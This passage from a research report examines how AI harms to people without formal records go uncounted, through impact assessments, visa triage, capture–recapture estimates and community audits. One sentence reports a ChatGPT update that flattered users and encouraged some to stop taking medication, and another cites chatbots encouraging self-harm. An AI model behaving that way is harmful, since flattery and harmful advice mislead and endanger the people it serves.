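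Officials then list the people affected. One question in the Canadian assessment is whether clients or their representatives, the media, audits or parliamentary committees have already raised harms from the existing service. Harms to people who seldom complain or attract journalists will rarely have been raised, so an official could truthfully answer no. The assessment can then repeat an undercount from earlier records. Another question is whether the system's data represent "the clients being served". If a pension office has always turned away people without birth certificates, its data may represent its clients very well and still leave those people out.

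Other questions cover these people better. Officials must rate the harm to individuals whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and explain the rating. But the Treasury Board's guide tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know an answer. For the question about overlooked people, that is presumably "little to no impact". A department that has no idea how many eligible people lack papers would then get a lower risk score than one that has found out and rates the harm as serious. The score determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

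Consultation can earn at most 10 of the 77 points for reducing risk. A department that earns at least 80% of the points, or 62, gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. The other questions are worth 67 points, so a department could get the full reduction without consulting anyone inside or outside government, although other rules require it to consult its lawyers.

The Canadian list of possible consultees does not require anyone to be registered. It includes the general public, clients, and "Indigenous organizations, Elders, and leadership", so an Elder could speak for a community that has no legal personality. But officials may choose academics and industry instead. Article 27 doesn't mention consultation, although a non-binding recital in the Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil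 society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a more thorough method, but they don't have to use it.

A group left out early in the process is also left out of the severity step. Article 27 requires a description of the risks to the groups that the organisation has identified, so if it has not identified Romani speakers, the description will omit the risks to them.

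Publication also leaves some people out. A visa applicant who reads neither English nor French cannot check what a Canadian assessment says about people like her. In the EU, public authorities must put a summary of their findings in the database of high-risk systems, but the exception for policing and migration that applies to other details also applies to these summaries.

The July amendment may narrow the EU's assessments further. Organisations can now refer to, or copy from, the assessment that data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that reduces fundamental rights to data protection. An analysis that starts from the data an office holds could easily overlook people the office has no data about. Organisations may be tempted to take the shortcut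 because many that develop or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025). Much will depend on the template questionnaire that the European Commission's AI Office has to write.

### Canada's visa assessments

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The software can also find that a straightforward applicant is eligible, but officers make the final decision in every case, including every refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

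IRCC rated the system Level II, or moderate impact. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The department reported testing for gender bias, but Das and colleagues found that it did not substantially address nationality or financial means, which applicants thought mattered a great deal. It consulted academics, the federal privacy commissioner and immigration lawyers, among others. Lawyers can speak for applicants, though mainly for those who can afford one. The department's evidence included bias tests, audit trails and a review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency, which praised the model as transparent. Many of the supporting documents are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the bias tests covered other groups.

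Applicants wrote mostly about refusals they could not understand and about waiting. One said IRCC had refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, although he had reported having C$1,500 for the stop. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but IRCC had already refused them once. IRCC rated the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. No severity rating specifically covers waiting, though officials could mention it when rating effects on health or economic interests.

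This fits Metcalf's argument, but it doesn't prove that the software harmed anyone. Officers refused these applications, and people waited for visas long before the software existed. Das and colleagues argue that handling simple cases faster does little for complicated ones, but it could also give officers more time for them. Comparing waiting times for each tier before and after the software arrived would help settle this. The Reddit evidence is also thin. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts the researchers collected concerned visitor visas, and they did not treat the posts as representative. Applicants who don't use English-language forums are probably missing from the posts as well as from the assessment.

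IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), for a similar system that sorts work permit applications made inside Canada, shows in more detail how officials arrive at a low rating. The form asked how "the decision" would affect people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests. IRCC answered "little to no impact" every time, reasoning that the tools could approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse it. Elsewhere on the form, it agreed that the stakes of the decisions were very high. These answers are consistent if the impact ratings cover only the software and the stakes are those of the permit decision. But the impact questions were about the decision, and by answering them for the software, IRCC left the effects of a refusal out of the ratings.

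The four ratings of effects on people together added four points to a total of 52, as many as the system's connection to other computer systems. IRCC got no points for secrecy because it said the algorithm was not a trade secret, even though it kept the rules unpublished to protect the immigration system.

IRCC also answered that the applicants were not "particularly vulnerable", an answer that added nothing to the score. It said the tools did not use low-quality data, such as data with missing values. Excluding such data is a sensible precaution against mistakes, but an applicant with gaps in her file probably has less chance of a quick approval. The 2025 questionnaire is better on both points. Officials must now identify any equity-denied groups that the programme serves, and say whether anyone could suffer because the department did not apply the tool to them.

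### A community without title

People who live beside a data centre may never be subject to a decision its computers make. Canada's form includes a question about the effect of building and running a system on "an environmental ecosystem", but not directly about the people who live there. Article 27 covers the use of AI systems, not the buildings that house them. Harm of this kind falls to environmental and planning law.

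The authorities did not consult the Anacé about TikTok's data centre because the community has no land title. The official consultation therefore does not show whether the Anacé objected, and a reader could easily mistake the absence of objections for consent. In this case at least, the community was not hard to find, since the Anacé have campaigned publicly against the project. Prosecutors have also demanded a full environmental impact study, which implies that the developers obtained their permits without one.

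Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which Brazil has ratified, treats a people's identification of itself as Indigenous as a fundamental criterion, and this test does not depend on land title. Governments must consult such peoples about measures that may affect them directly. Land title can still help show who will be affected, but a community shouldn't need it to be consulted.

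The convention does not help informal settlements whose residents are not Indigenous or tribal. Those residents would depend on ordinary planning rules, which often give notice to registered owners and recorded addresses. A notice at the site and a public meeting would reach some of the residents missing from those records.

### Groups that policies name

Governments often name vulnerable groups in their AI policies, but many show little sign of carrying out those policies. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. It found that 55 countries had a framework (a law, strategy or set of principles) on gender and AI, but only 24 of those showed evidence of implementing it. For children's rights, 55 countries had a framework and 27 of those showed evidence of implementing it. Frameworks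 on cultural and linguistic diversity existed in 47 countries, though few required developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions.

A named group also needs a way to challenge a system. According to Financial Nigeria, the Index found that many governments lack redress mechanisms. Only 18% of countries, or about 24, require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, so in most countries a person who loses a benefit has no official list to consult. Civil society organisations have a working way to take part in governing AI in 36 countries, but a community without an organisation may not be able to use it.

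Environmental protection is weaker still. 27% of countries have a framework that addresses AI's effects on the environment, and 83% of those frameworks are not binding, which leaves roughly six countries with binding rules.

The Index measures what governments have published, not how much harm people suffer, so a government that helps people without announcing it would score badly, and one that publishes many plans could look better than it is. Its headline findings don't cover people without legal identity, so the gap for them may be larger or smaller than the gap for women and children. Low scores also don't necessarily reflect indifference. There was evidence that 55% of active frameworks worldwide, and 45% in the Global South, had been implemented, and in a foreword the UN Development Programme attributes low implementation to shortages of money, expertise and bargaining power.

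### Forecasts and the limits of consultation

An official who fills in these forms might reply that an assessment is a forecast, and that it is unfair to judge it as a count because nobody can list every harm in advance. The official could add that no department can consult everyone a national system might affect.

Risks are hard to anticipate, and Canada's rules allow for this by requiring departments to complete the AIA at the design stage and again before launch, then review it on a schedule. Naming a group in the assessment helps even when the forecast turns out to be poor, because somebody can compare the forecast with what happened. If a department predicts that few people without identity documents will lose a benefit, later refusals can prove it wrong. If it never mentions them, there is no prediction to check, and the department may not collect the figures that would reveal the problem.

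Somebody also has to make the comparison. Canadian departments review their own assessments, and the Treasury Board oversees compliance. Under Article 27, an organisation must update its assessment when it considers that something has changed and notify the authority of the results, but it does not have to wait for approval. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a stronger arrangement, in which a public agency would order consultation with the people affected, require developers to address harms that a design change could reduce, and publish parts of the assessment.

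A department doesn't need to consult everyone. If 5% of a group could not complete a new form, officials who tried it out on 59 randomly chosen members would have a 95% chance of meeting at least one person who could not complete it. Doing the same for ten groups would take about 600 interviews, a small number for a system that handles hundreds of thousands of applications. Choosing people at random is harder, because nobody has a list of the group. If officials interview only people whom a charity already knows, they will tend to miss the most isolated. Some people, such as migrants who fear deportation, may also have good reasons not to take part.

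Canada could make an easier change by scoring "we don't know" as highly as the worst answer, which would reverse its current rule. A department could then lower its score only by finding out about the people it might be overlooking. Some officials would probably guess instead, so the rule would work only if the Treasury Board checked their evidence. Its guide already tells departments to have documents ready on request.

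## How can an undercount be estimated when the missing cases left no record?

Suppose a regulator receives ten complaints about a benefits office's software from speakers of one minority language. The number could be low because the software assessed few of these speakers, because it rarely harmed the ones it assessed, or because few of the people it harmed complained.

| Invented situation | People assessed | People wrongly refused | Share who complain | Complaints |
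|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little exposure | 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Little harm | 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Little reporting | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

Ten times as many people lose their benefits in the last situation as in the others, but the regulator's files look the same in all three. Waiting for more complaints would not help, because the files would grow at the same speed in all three. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that a city faces a version of this problem if it knows only which fallen trees residents have reported, because it cannot separate how often trees fall from how readily residents report them.

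Every method of estimating the undercount adds information that the complaints lack, such as a survey, another list, or figures on how many people used the system. This information often misses the same people the complaints missed.

### Asking a sample of people

A survey can reach people who never complained. Researchers choose people at random, ask whether they have suffered a particular harm, and ask those who have whether they reported it. The share who did is a direct estimate of capture probability.

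Mengesha and colleagues used a survey-based reporting rate to estimate the number of victims of investment scams involving deepfakes. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud, about one in 21, complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, and 4,400 of them mentioned AI. At the survey rate, those 4,400 complaints imply about 92,000 victims. Mengesha and colleagues instead applied the rate to some 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and got about 1.24 million. The surveys help account for victims who don't complain, but nobody knows how many of the scams used AI, so the totals differ more than tenfold.

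A single complaint rate for all victims also does not show how groups differ. Estimating a rate for each group takes a large sample. If a survey of 2,000 people includes 40 speakers of a minority language and software has harmed 5% of them, researchers should expect to find two victims among those speakers, far too few to estimate how often victims in that group complain.

Surveys work well for fraud because most victims eventually notice that their money is gone. They work less well for harms that are hard to detect or trace to AI, such as a wrongly refused loan.

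Interviewers also need to know where to look. France's official survey of homeless people left out those who slept rough without using any services and those in towns of fewer than 20,000 inhabitants, according to *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* (Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues, 2014). Those are the people least likely to appear in a service's records.

### Comparing two lists

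Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, works on lists of people.

Suppose an ombudsman has a list of 60 people whom software wrongly refused a benefit, a charity has a list of 50, and 10 people are on both. The ombudsman's list includes 10 of the charity's 50 cases, or 20%. If the charity's cases are a fair sample of all the wrong refusals, the ombudsman must have found about 20% of all of them too, and 60 is 20% of 300. In general, if the lists have *n1* and *n2* cases and share *m*, the estimated total is

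N = n1 × n2 / m = 60 × 50 / 10 = 300.

Together, the lists contain 100 different people (60 + 50 − 10), so about 200 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten shared cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 150 to 450.

Vuillermoz and colleagues used this formula to estimate how many homeless people died in France from 2008 to 2010. An association that collects reports of such deaths from charities, institutions, relatives and the media provided a list of 754 usable cases. National data included 241 death certificates on which a doctor had mentioned homelessness. The researchers estimated that the lists shared 27 deaths, which gives a total of 6,730, with an interval from 4,381 to 9,079. About six in seven of the deaths were on neither list. France registers all deaths, so nearly all these people had a death certificate, but the certificates did not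 mention homelessness. Doctors were supposed to mention it only if they thought it had contributed to the death.

The method can also measure how much more one group is undercounted than another, if researchers make a separate estimate for each. The association's usable cases covered an estimated 18% of homeless deaths in the Paris area and 9% elsewhere. The intervals overlap (11% to 39% for the Paris area, 6% to 17% elsewhere), so the difference is only suggestive, but it fits the association's known reliance on local initiatives.

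Matching people across lists is hard when they have few official documents. The medical data had no names, so the French researchers matched deaths by age, sex, place and date. They dropped 391 of the association's 1,145 cases because missing or inaccurate details prevented a match. If researchers don't recognise that two entries are for the same person, the estimate goes up. In the example of the ombudsman and the charity, spotting only five of the ten shared cases would double the estimate to 600. People whose names officials spell in several ways, or who don't know their date of birth, are the most likely to go unmatched, so the method can exaggerate the undercount for the groups most relevant to this report.

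### When the lists reach the same people

The formula assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. In practice, people who have reached one institution often reach another. For example, a charity may help somebody with a form and then take her case to the ombudsman. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that people who have enrolled once in a welfare or healthcare scheme are more likely to enrol again.

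Suppose there are 300 wrong refusals, 100 of them among well-connected people and 200 among isolated people. The ombudsman hears from 48 of the well-connected people and 12 of the isolated ones, and the charity hears from 40 and 10. The lists still have 60 and 50 cases, but they now share about 20, nearly all of them from well-connected people. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 20 = 150, half the true number, because the large overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

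The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) faced this problem when it used two databases to estimate how many people the police kill. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that estimates deaths in armed conflicts, doubted that the databases were independent. Its statisticians have typically found that a killing on one list is more likely than average to be on another, according to HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) explains that lists tend to include well-known victims killed in daylight, in a town, in front of bystanders willing to report it. Lum and Ball used HRDAG's work in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria to estimate that the BJS study had missed about a quarter of the killings, according to HRDAG's *That Higher Count Of Police Killings* (2015).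 The case that the BJS estimate was too low is convincing, but the size of the correction depends on whether American lists overlap as much as lists of wartime deaths do.

If victims tend to complain only once, to either the ombudsman or the charity, few cases will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because researchers need a third source to check how two lists depend on each other. The review found only one study that had used three or more.

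Adding more lists does not help count people who cannot appear on any of them. Suppose software wrongly refuses another 200 people who speak none of the languages the ombudsman or the charity uses. They cannot appear on either list, so *n1*, *n2* and *m* stay the same and the formula still gives 300. The true total is 500, which lies outside the confidence interval. Capture–recapture estimates how many harmed people had some chance of being recorded. Among people without formal records, that number may be much smaller than the total harmed.

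Researchers do not appear to have applied capture–recapture to AI incidents yet, and the two main databases would be a poor place to start. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably share many sources. For 2025, they found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and three in the OECD monitor. If two cases appeared in both, the formula would give a total of nine. Yet they estimate that about 4 million such conversations took place that year, nearly all of which had no chance of reaching either database. Adding the AIAAIC repository as a third list would not solve this, because all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, according to Jiao and colleagues.

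Wrongly deleted posts in a single language would suit the method better. A researcher could compare appeals to an outside body with cases a local organisation had gathered by asking people in person, matching them by the post's web address.

A good estimate may show that most of an undercount affects all groups alike. *Government Data Undercounts Police Killings by More Than Half, Study Finds* (Equal Justice Initiative, 2021) describes a study in *The Lancet*, which found that official statistics omitted 17,100 of the 30,800 deaths from police violence in the US between 1980 and 2018. The share missing was nearly 60% for Black Americans, the highest for any group, and just over 55% overall. Correcting the official count means multiplying it by almost 2.5 for Black Americans and by about 2.2 for the whole population. The difference in undercounting is small compared with both the overall undercount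 and the disparity in the killings themselves, since the police were 3.5 times as likely to kill Black Americans as white Americans.

### Counting repeated reports

New Yorkers report fallen branches and damaged trees through 311, the same helpline that misdirected complaints about hiring software. Several people may report the same branch, and Liu and colleagues realised that they could use these duplicates to measure how readily people report problems. The first report tells the city that a problem exists, so any further reports before an inspector comes show how often people in that place report a known problem.

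Suppose residents report ten fallen branches in one district, then file 20 more reports about the same branches before inspectors arrive. The time between first report and inspection adds up to 40 days across the ten branches, so each branch draws one further report every two days on average. If residents were just as likely to report a branch before its first report, a new branch goes unreported for an average of two days.

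A researcher can also use the rate to calculate the capture probability without knowing how many branches fell. If reports arrive at random at a rate of λ a day and a problem lasts *T* days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−λT). A branch that lies in this district for ten days has a less than 1% chance of going unreported. In a district with one report every 20 days, the chance is about 61%.

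Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020, after removing duplicates from the same caller. They estimated that residents took an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For underground root damage, the estimates were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems of the same kind and severity three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster where incomes were higher and where more residents were white or had degrees.

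The number of duplicate reports alone would have been misleading. Manhattan had fewer reports per problem than Queens (1.12 versus 1.31), partly because inspectors reached its trees sooner, which left less time for another call.

The researchers tested the model using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on 4 August 2020. They knew roughly when the storm had brought trees down, so they could compare the actual reporting delays with the model's predictions. The predictions matched average delays for groups of similar incidents well (a correlation of 0.88) but individual delays poorly (0.20). The model also treats about two-thirds of the problems as ones that would never attract another report, such as a request to plant a tree.

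The method requires several people to encounter the same problem independently. Most harms from automated decisions are private, because one person loses a pension or a post and nobody else sees it. Liu and colleagues suggest also applying the method to software bugs, which some AI faults resemble. If a public chatbot gives the wrong emergency number in Dholuo, many users may see the error, and repeated reports would show how readily Dholuo speakers report faults compared with English speakers. But if no Dholuo speaker reports a fault, there is no first report to start from. New York's pattern also may not hold elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite work from India, where marginalised communities tend to use formal channels to reach the government while dominant groups rely on informal ones.

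### Testing whether one group reports too often

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) examine the narrower question of whether individual reports about one system can show which groups it harms most, even if nobody knows the total harm. They compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who used the system. If women under 25 make up 5% of a lender's applicants and 12% of the people who report an unfair refusal, their share of the reports is 2.4 times their share of the applicants.

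A group that is over-represented in reports may suffer more harm or may report harm more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how much more readily any group reports. If no group files more than 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the population as a whole, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

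Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator would like to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But an ordinary significance test, repeated after every report, would eventually raise a false alarm. One of the paper's solutions works like a bet. For each group, the test tracks an imaginary stake, which is bet on each new report coming from that group. The odds are set so that the stake grows on average only if the group is over-represented by more than a chosen amount. With 29 groups and a 10% tolerance for false alarms, the test flags a group once its stake has multiplied by 290. A group that is not over-represented by that much has at most a one in 290 chance of ever being flagged, so the chance of any false alarm among the 29 is at most 10%.

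The researchers tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They set the threshold at twice the expected share to allow for some groups filing far more mistaken reports than others. The betting test processed reports in the order they arrived. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk. However, the researchers already knew which illness to look for, and doctors and manufacturers had to file some of the reports, so detection did not depend only on patients recognising the harm.

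Dai and colleagues' other case, US mortgage lending, is closer to automated decisions. Journalists had found racial disparities in mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with healthy finances. Rejected applicants had no central place to report, so the researchers simulated reports from data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders. In one version, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances filed a report, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. With the threshold at 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test raised its first alarm after 638 reports on average. The group it flagged had been refused without justification about 1.7 times as often as average. With the threshold at 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 reports.

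In these simulations, willingness to report depended on applicants' finances and not directly on their language, race or papers, which leaves out the case that matters most for an undercount. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and is harmed at twice the average rate, but files only a quarter as many reports per harm. It will account for 5% of the reports, half its expected share, so a test for over-representation will never flag it. The reports alone can't show how readily the group reports harm, but if a survey found that it did so a quarter as readily, a researcher could divide 0.5 by 0.25 and recover the true harm rate of twice the average.

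Small groups are harder to detect because the test generally flags the larger of two equally over-represented groups sooner, and the mortgage analysis dropped any group below 0.1% of applicants. The researcher must also know each group's share of the people who used the system, which may be impossible for a group without a label. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* describes how field workers sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population by handing out memorable objects, such as brightly coloured bracelets, and later asking a new sample who received one. This method needs no names or documents, but the field workers must be able to meet everyone in the population.

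The test does not suit the AI Incident Database, which collects unusual events involving many different systems. It could work for a regulator that takes complaints about one lender or benefits office, if enough people complain. Even the fastest of the paper's three tests needed 34 reports to raise an alarm about the vaccine, while New York received two complaints in two years under its law on hiring software.

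### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed their procedure for AI harms and tried it on several. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and the period to be studied. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each of two periods. Comparing the periods shows whether a system is becoming more dangerous or only more widely used.

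The procedure has four tiers, the best of which is direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, she asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, she declines to give an estimate. Incident databases provide only a lower bound on harm.

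Self-driving cars are the easiest case, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Recorded crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

For chatbots and self-harm, the researchers had to combine partial sources. They estimated that 2.4 million of the roughly 4 million conversations in which US users sought support in 2024 were harmful, as were 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for the uncertainty in their figures, the researchers gave a weight of 59% to the conclusion that exposure was growing while the harm per conversation fell, and 32% to the evidence being too weak to classify.

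Campaigners and journalists document a handful of wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition each year. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police, who run most of these searches, publish no overall count. The true number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between these figures.

A database that misses most incidents can still show how their number changes over time. If it captures 5% of incidents in each of two years, the percentage change in its counts matches the percentage change in actual incidents. This doesn't hold for comparisons between two groups in the same year, because the database may capture a different share of each group's incidents. A trend for one group can also mislead if reporting becomes easier, for example because a complaints body adds a form in that group's language.

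Declining to estimate is better than treating missing data as an absence of harm, as Canada's impact assessment tends to do. But if data is missing mainly for certain groups, declining leaves out the harm to those groups. The researchers could estimate harm from chatbots because OpenAI had published figures, though they had to assume those figures applied equally to all US users. They probably couldn't estimate harm to users who write in Haitian Creole unless a company published its figures by language.

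## Can harms be counted without making people register?

Most methods of estimating an undercount need a list of people, and people without formal records often have good reasons to stay off lists. Registering makes them easier to count, but also easier for an immigration service, a tax office or a vindictive employer to find.

### Why some people refuse

Many immigrants living in the United States without permission pay income tax, using a number issued to people who cannot get a Social Security number. After Watergate, Congress barred the tax agency, the IRS, from sharing taxpayers' details with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025 the IRS nevertheless began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond,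 2026) reports that ICE was supposed to supply an address for each person, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode.

The IRS had given ICE 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the practice. An appeals court upheld the block in September 2026. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports an IRS engineer's warning that the system was extremely likely to supply wrong addresses and target the wrong people. The law eventually protected taxpayers, but too late for those whose addresses ICE already had.

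Sinti and Roma in Germany have a much older reason for distrust. According to *Antiziganismus in der Polizei* (End, 2026), a report on racism against them in the police, their registration helped drive the introduction of police fingerprinting in imperial Germany. The Nazis later murdered Sinti and Roma across Europe. West German police went on registering them separately, and in 1982 the interior ministers agreed to continue under the code "ZN", short for "gypsy name". According to Roma Sinti Holocaust Memorial Day's *protests against special registration by the police*, 250 people, including concentration camp survivors, demonstrated against this registration in January 1983. Officials promised to remove the code immediately, but the police then renamed the field "HWAO".

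The Zentralrat Deutscher Sinti und Roma, the main body representing Germany's Sinti and Roma, supports the view that the country's constitution bars the state from collecting ethnic data. It said so in response to the far-right AfD party, which keeps asking state governments for such figures.

Some Indigenous communities in Canada keep census takers out. The elected council of Six Nations, a large community in Ontario, refused them entry in 2016 because it was concerned about residents' privacy, according to CTV News' *Six Nations residents told to ignore census reminders*. Statistics Canada's *Incompletely enumerated reserves and settlements* lists 63 communities without 2021 figures, but attributes many of the gaps to pandemic restrictions and forest fires.

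### Why others insist on checking

The US Treasury wants taxpayers to state whether they are citizens or have permission to work. According to Sweet's *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* (2026), it argues that some immigrants without legal status collect tax credits they are not entitled to. Administration officials say the question could save up to $2 billion. Critics suspect the real purpose is deportation, but any scheme that pays out public money needs some way to tell who qualifies. The lawyers in the Anthropic case made a similar argument about unregistered books, and the Dutch childcare scheme, which asked for little proof, reportedly paid thousands of parents by mistake.

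In *Census collection in select northern and remote communities*, Statistics Canada tells households that the law requires them to answer and requires the agency to keep their answers confidential. It also says that it uses immigration and tax records to shorten the form, which may worry some people.

Refusing to be counted also makes harm harder to prove, because a community needs local figures to show that software treats it worse than its neighbours. When 22 reserves were missing from Canada's 2006 census, Peter Dinsdale, who headed an association of Indigenous community centres, called the result "a severe under-count". He also said the census was still the best source available, according to Metro's *Census offers detailed snapshot of aboriginals but thousands not counted*. The missing communities barely affect national totals but can badly distort local ones.

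The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An office has to know who is claiming to pay compensation, but to count a harm it only has to know that the harm happened and has not already been counted.

The Zentralrat opposes ethnic registers, but in *Umsetzung des Strategischen EU-Rahmens für Gleichstellung, Inklusion und Partizipation* (2020) it welcomed plans for an independent office to monitor attacks on Sinti and Roma. The government has funded such an office, MIA, since 2021. MIA's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2024* describes a common online portal through which regional offices record incidents. MIA recorded 1,678 incidents in 2024, according to osna.fm's *Anti-Gypsyist Hate Crimes Surge in Germany, Report Links Rise to Societal Shift*, while police recorded 195 crimes that year, according to a Bundestag paper.

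MIA also records incidents that are not crimes, so the police did not necessarily miss the other 1,483. MIA's total rose to 2,076 in 2025, and ERGO Network's *Why Germany's antigypsyism matters for all of Europe* attributes part of the rise to Sinti and Roma having somewhere to report. MIA counts incidents without a list of who is Sinti or Roma in Germany, which shows that a community can reject registration and still want a count. Many members remain wary of data collection. Roma Civil Monitoring (2025) reports that German Sinti and Roma in particular reject it, and that the federal anti-discrimination agency is consulting them on standards for it.

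### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to count harms from individual reports. People affected by a particular system report bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time, looks for patterns, and acts when a pattern passes a threshold. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. Incident databases don't fit this description because they have no mechanism for acting on the reports they collect.

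A report does not need to include a name. The betting test requires only the reporter's demographic group, though some people will not want to disclose even that.

Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so their evidence comes from partial examples. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the bank, which must respond. This helps individuals, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from studying the complaints together. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that non-English speakers had the worst experience. YouTube never said whether it changed anything in response. FairFare pools pay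 data from rideshare drivers. It helped them organise and contributed to new legislation.

Informal reporting can work quickly when a fault is obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT within about a week, after users posted examples of it flattering people and encouraging some to stop taking medication. Dai and colleagues point out that faults affecting a small group seldom get this kind of attention. If ChatGPT had given bad advice only in Kikuyu, far fewer people could have complained, and almost nobody outside Kenya would have noticed.

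To work for people without papers, a reporting scheme needs to accept reports in their language, have a figure for how many of them used the AI system, and be run by an administrator with some power over that system. Such schemes are also easy to abuse. Campaigners can flood them with false reports, as they do with online reviews, and a developer that runs its own scheme can ignore or conceal the results. Independent schemes run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that couriers used to check their pay, no longer exists.

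Leaving out names does not always protect people. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a tool that a community uses to collect its members' conversations with chatbots, along with what each person wanted and how well the conversation went. Those details make the reports much more useful, but a conversation about an asylum claim could identify the person who wrote it.

### Audits run by affected communities

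In a community audit, people look for harms together instead of waiting for individuals to report them. The people affected know things that professional auditors don't. According to *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), professional auditors also have discretion over vague requirements and may have a commercial reason not to challenge their clients.

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe an audit of this kind. Sixteen queer people at an AI conference in 2025 formed four groups of four, and each group examined one type of system:

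- a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers
- a free chatbot that shows advertisements based on what users disclose
- software that removes sexual images from social media
- the work of labelling hateful posts to train such software

The groups had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet. It divided harms into content (what the system produces or removes), conduct (the behaviour it encourages), contact (the people it connects or separates) and contract (the terms people must accept). For each stage of a system's development, it listed questions such as whose data the developers had included. All four groups traced harms back to the earliest stages, when developers define the problem and collect data.

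Some of the harms would leave no record for an ordinary audit. The group studying image removal pointed out that creators who can't tell what the rules are learn to censor themselves, so the software never has to delete anything. The group studying labelling noted that queer workers in countries that criminalise homosexuality cannot report harm without risking prosecution. The group studying the therapy chatbot accepted that, for some teenagers in hostile homes, having it might be better than having nothing.

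Pranav and colleagues describe the workshop as a proof of concept. The participants all had backgrounds in AI and discussed types of system rather than real products. They all used the same worksheet, which may explain why their conclusions were so similar. No expert audited the same systems for comparison, so the study doesn't show that community audits find harms that other audits miss. It also produced a list of kinds of harm, not a count of the people harmed.

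The researchers did not ask participants about their demographics. That kept sensitive data out of the study, but it also means nobody can tell which queer people's experience it reflects. A community audit is open to a related abuse, because whoever chooses the participants, whether a company or the community's leaders, could leave out people likely to criticise them.

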